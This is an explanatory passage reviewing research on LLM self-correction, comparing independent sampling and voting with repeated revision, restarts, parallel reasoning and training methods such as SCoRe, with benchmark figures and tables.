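Independent sampling removes the draft. The model answers the same question several times from the original prompt, and software picks the most common answer. No answer can anchor on another because each has its own context.

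Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, in which copies of the model read one another's answers. A single answer by GPT-3.5 scored 76.7 per cent on GSM8K. Going from six responses to nine raised the score for voting from 85.3 to 88.2 per cent, but the score for debate stayed at about 83. The extra answers helped only when the model wrote them without seeing the earlier ones.

A vote can't correct an error that most of the answers share. If GPT-3.5 had the same 76.7 per cent chance of being right on every question, a majority of nine independent answers would be right about 96 per cent of the time. The vote scored only 88.2 per cent, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain questions. When the wrong answers to such a question agree, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. A fresh context doesn't fill gaps in a model's knowledge, because those gaps are in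 its weights.

Voting also multiplies the compute needed, and it works only when software can tell that two answers are the same, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays or plans.

### Why revisions vary so little

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) investigated why independent answers tend to beat successive revisions. They tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Gemini 2.5 models on the AIME 2025 problems and 167 programming problems. When revising, the model saw either its latest answer or all its earlier ones. Independent sampling did better overall for the same number of answers.

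Independent answers may have outscored revisions because they went through a selection step, such as a vote, while a chain of revisions ended with its last answer. Applying the same selection to the revisions narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. The revisions' longer context was another possible reason, but putting 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before each programming problem did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, which was 63.2 per cent with the code and 62.2 per cent without it.

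The best-supported explanation was that the models explored less. With earlier answers in view, they reasoned for much less time and wrote more similar solutions. On one measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when written independently and 0.96 when each revised the last. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave the answer 147 twice in a row with almost the same argument, though the right answer was 735. On the mathematics problems, "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its answer.

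When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only one new program, having earlier programs in its context improved the result. Independent sampling did better when there were several new programs to choose from. Earlier answers seem to improve a typical attempt but make it less likely that any of several attempts will find a different solution.

Precise feedback could make up for this. When the models received error messages from all the tests, including the normally hidden ones, revision caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. Outside a benchmark, a complete set of tests is rarely available.

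### Restart or repair?

If a test can recognise a correct result, a fresh attempt is the better choice when

P(success | fresh attempt) ÷ cost of a fresh attempt > P(success | repair) ÷ cost of a repair

Suppose a fresh attempt uses 1,000 tokens and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while a repair uses 500 tokens and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Repair is better, because it yields 0.4 expected successes per 1,000 tokens and a fresh attempt yields 0.3. If the next repair has only a 10 per cent chance of success, it yields 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, and the model should start again.

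A fresh attempt's chance of success has to be estimated from problems the model has already failed. For example, a model might solve half of its problems 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent of the time. Its average is 60 per cent, but after one failure the problem is probably a hard one, so a fresh attempt succeeds only 37.5 per cent of the time.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated repair loses its effect. They tested 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and fitted the curve

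E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. Most models lost 60 to 80 per cent of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. Survivor bias explains some of this.

Their test of restarting is more informative because each of the nine models had six attempts at each problem, with or without a restart. To restart, the software cleared everything except the original problem from the conversation, at a point calculated from each model's curve. Average accuracy was 81.2 per cent with continuous repair, 85.2 per cent with a restart after one to three attempts, and 84.7 per cent with a later restart. Llama-3.1-8B gained most, rising from 72.6 to 82.3 per cent, or 16 more problems. Two models solved one problem fewer with the early restart, but all nine improved with the later one.

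These gains may be somewhat overstated, since Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart points using the same problems on which they measured the gains. The test also provides little evidence about strong models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, which left almost nothing for a restart to improve.

Verma compared fresh attempts with repairs based on real test output, with and without a written reflection. Fresh attempts did best for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tied for best at 7 billion, using 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens. The test output helped no more than just telling the model that its program was wrong. Seeing the failed program also hurt results in a second family of models.

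Stronger models can get more out of repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five independent attempts for four models on HumanEval. Repair did at least as well for all but the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter model, and used 11 to 54 per cent fewer tokens. Some of that saving probably arose because repair stopped once a program worked, while the other method always drew five samples. Stronger models' failed programs are more likely to be nearly right, so discarding them loses more useful work.

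*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that six of the nine in which a model directs the work, including OpenHands and Codex CLI, only refine a failed attempt and never restart. Restarting a long task can waste hours of useful work, and it doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to files. A less drastic option is to stop revising sooner. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that each round of refinement brought a smaller gain, while total cost rose roughly linearly. A stopping rule based on a single threshold did better than a fixed number of rounds.

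### Several lines of reasoning at once

A reasoning model can commit itself to a bad approach long before it finishes a draft. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) call this "tunnel vision" in *ParaThinker*. They took reasoning that had led DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to wrong answers on AIME 2024, kept between 0 and 1,600 tokens from the start, and had the same model continue. The more of the flawed opening they kept, the less accurate the model was. Yang, Lee and colleagues had found similar harm from inserted openings, but they took the wrong solutions from a different model, while *ParaThinker* used the model's own mistakes.

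ParaThinker trains a model to write several lines of reasoning at once. Special tokens start each line, and the model writes each one without access to the others. In a final stage, it reads them all and writes one answer. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One line, up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2 | 67.4 |
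| One line, up to 128,000 tokens | 49.8 | 68.9 |
| Eight lines of up to 16,000 tokens, with a vote | 60.4 | 76.4 |
| Eight lines merged by ParaThinker | 63.2 | 77.0 |
| Eight lines merged by the original model | 35.7 | 57.7 |

Extending a single line of reasoning hardly helped, but using the same maximum number of tokens for eight separate lines did. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also found that parallel reasoning made better use of a fixed budget than extending one line. An ordinary vote could provide most of ParaThinker's gain without any training, but voting only works when software can compare the answers.

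The last row shows the risk of simply pasting several drafts into one prompt. The original models did much worse when they had to merge the eight lines than when software counted their answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how these models handle positions in a very long context.

Parallel reasoning uses more computation but not necessarily much more time. On a single GPU, producing 16 lines of reasoning took less than twice as long as producing one. The GPU served only one request at a time in that test, and a busy server would have less spare capacity.

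### Training models to revise

Fine-tuning on correction traces and adding "Wait" both helped models fix planted errors, but training a model to correct its own errors has proved harder. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on wrong solutions to mathematics problems paired with right ones. Accuracy rose only from 52.4 per cent on the first answer to 54.2 per cent on the second. When they added pairs in which both solutions were right, to discourage harmful changes, the model scored 55.0 per cent on both answers because it no longer changed any wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones.

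Ordinary reinforcement learning also produced models that left their first answers almost unchanged. A model can earn the reward for a correct second answer by correcting its first, or by giving its best answer immediately and repeating it. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, so the reward does not favour learning to correct.

The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for correct second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the untrained model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving the first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives

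bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. Repairing an answer earns α, breaking one costs α, and repeating one earns nothing extra.

The table gives percentages of all problems. The programming tests used Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Model | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
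| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Programming, untrained | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

In mathematics, reviewing its answers lowered the model's score by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. But 14.4 points of that 15.6-point improvement came from breaking fewer right answers, not from repairing more wrong ones. In programming, the trained model repaired almost twice as many problems as before, which is better evidence that training can loosen the hold of a flawed draft.

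Revision by a trained model can also complement independent sampling. With a budget of 32 solutions per mathematics problem, voting over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting gained 10.5.

Later work suggests that getting a model to change its answers more often doesn't do much by itself. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, trained models to check each answer and revise it only if the check found an error. They also rebuilt SCoRe, whose code was not public, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately with PAG, SCoRe and ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning. SCoRe kept the model changing its answers more often than ordinary training did, but final accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.9 per cent with SCoRe and 64.0 with ordinary training. PAG reached 65.2. The untrained model scored 52.4 after review, and under every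 method most of the improvement was already in the first answer.

Training a model on examples with one answer each can also teach it to repeat its first answer. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model this way to write code that reproduces a chart, and more than 80 per cent of its second answers repeated the first. They then fine-tuned it on successful revisions and used reinforcement learning. They got the best results by first rewarding the better revisions of one shared draft per chart, then training drafting and revising together.

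Successful corrections are also rare during training (*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, 2026), so a model has few examples to learn from. Training can't draw out an ability the model lacks, either. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reinforcement learning did not teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct themselves in that language.

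Training can improve a model's ability to start over rather than its ability to repair an answer. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) describes models trained on records of exploration that included restarts. On science questions, the chance that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct would follow a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 29 to 51 per cent. On programming problems, Qwen3-8B became worse at repairing its answers but better when it restarted. Both results come from problems used in training, so they may not carry over to new problems.

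Loosening a model's hold on wrong answers is useful only if the model keeps its right ones. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) gave models arguments against their answers, mostly written by other models. When Qwen3-8B was right and the challenge was wrong, it ended with the right answer only 53.3 per cent of the time. When it was wrong and the challenge was right, it did so 84.1 per cent of the time. Gemma-2 9B scored 25.1 and 93.2 per cent. Both models gave way too easily, which is the opposite of anchoring, and training with SCoRe did not help.

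Abbasloo and Cheng then had each model answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge that argument and answer again. The training penalised giving up a right answer as much as rejecting a valid objection. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the share of right answers that the models gave up when strong challengers disputed them, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma.

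All these training methods require access to the model's weights and many problems whose answers software can check. Someone using a closed model to write a report or a plan usually has neither, but can still open a new session or ask for several independent drafts.
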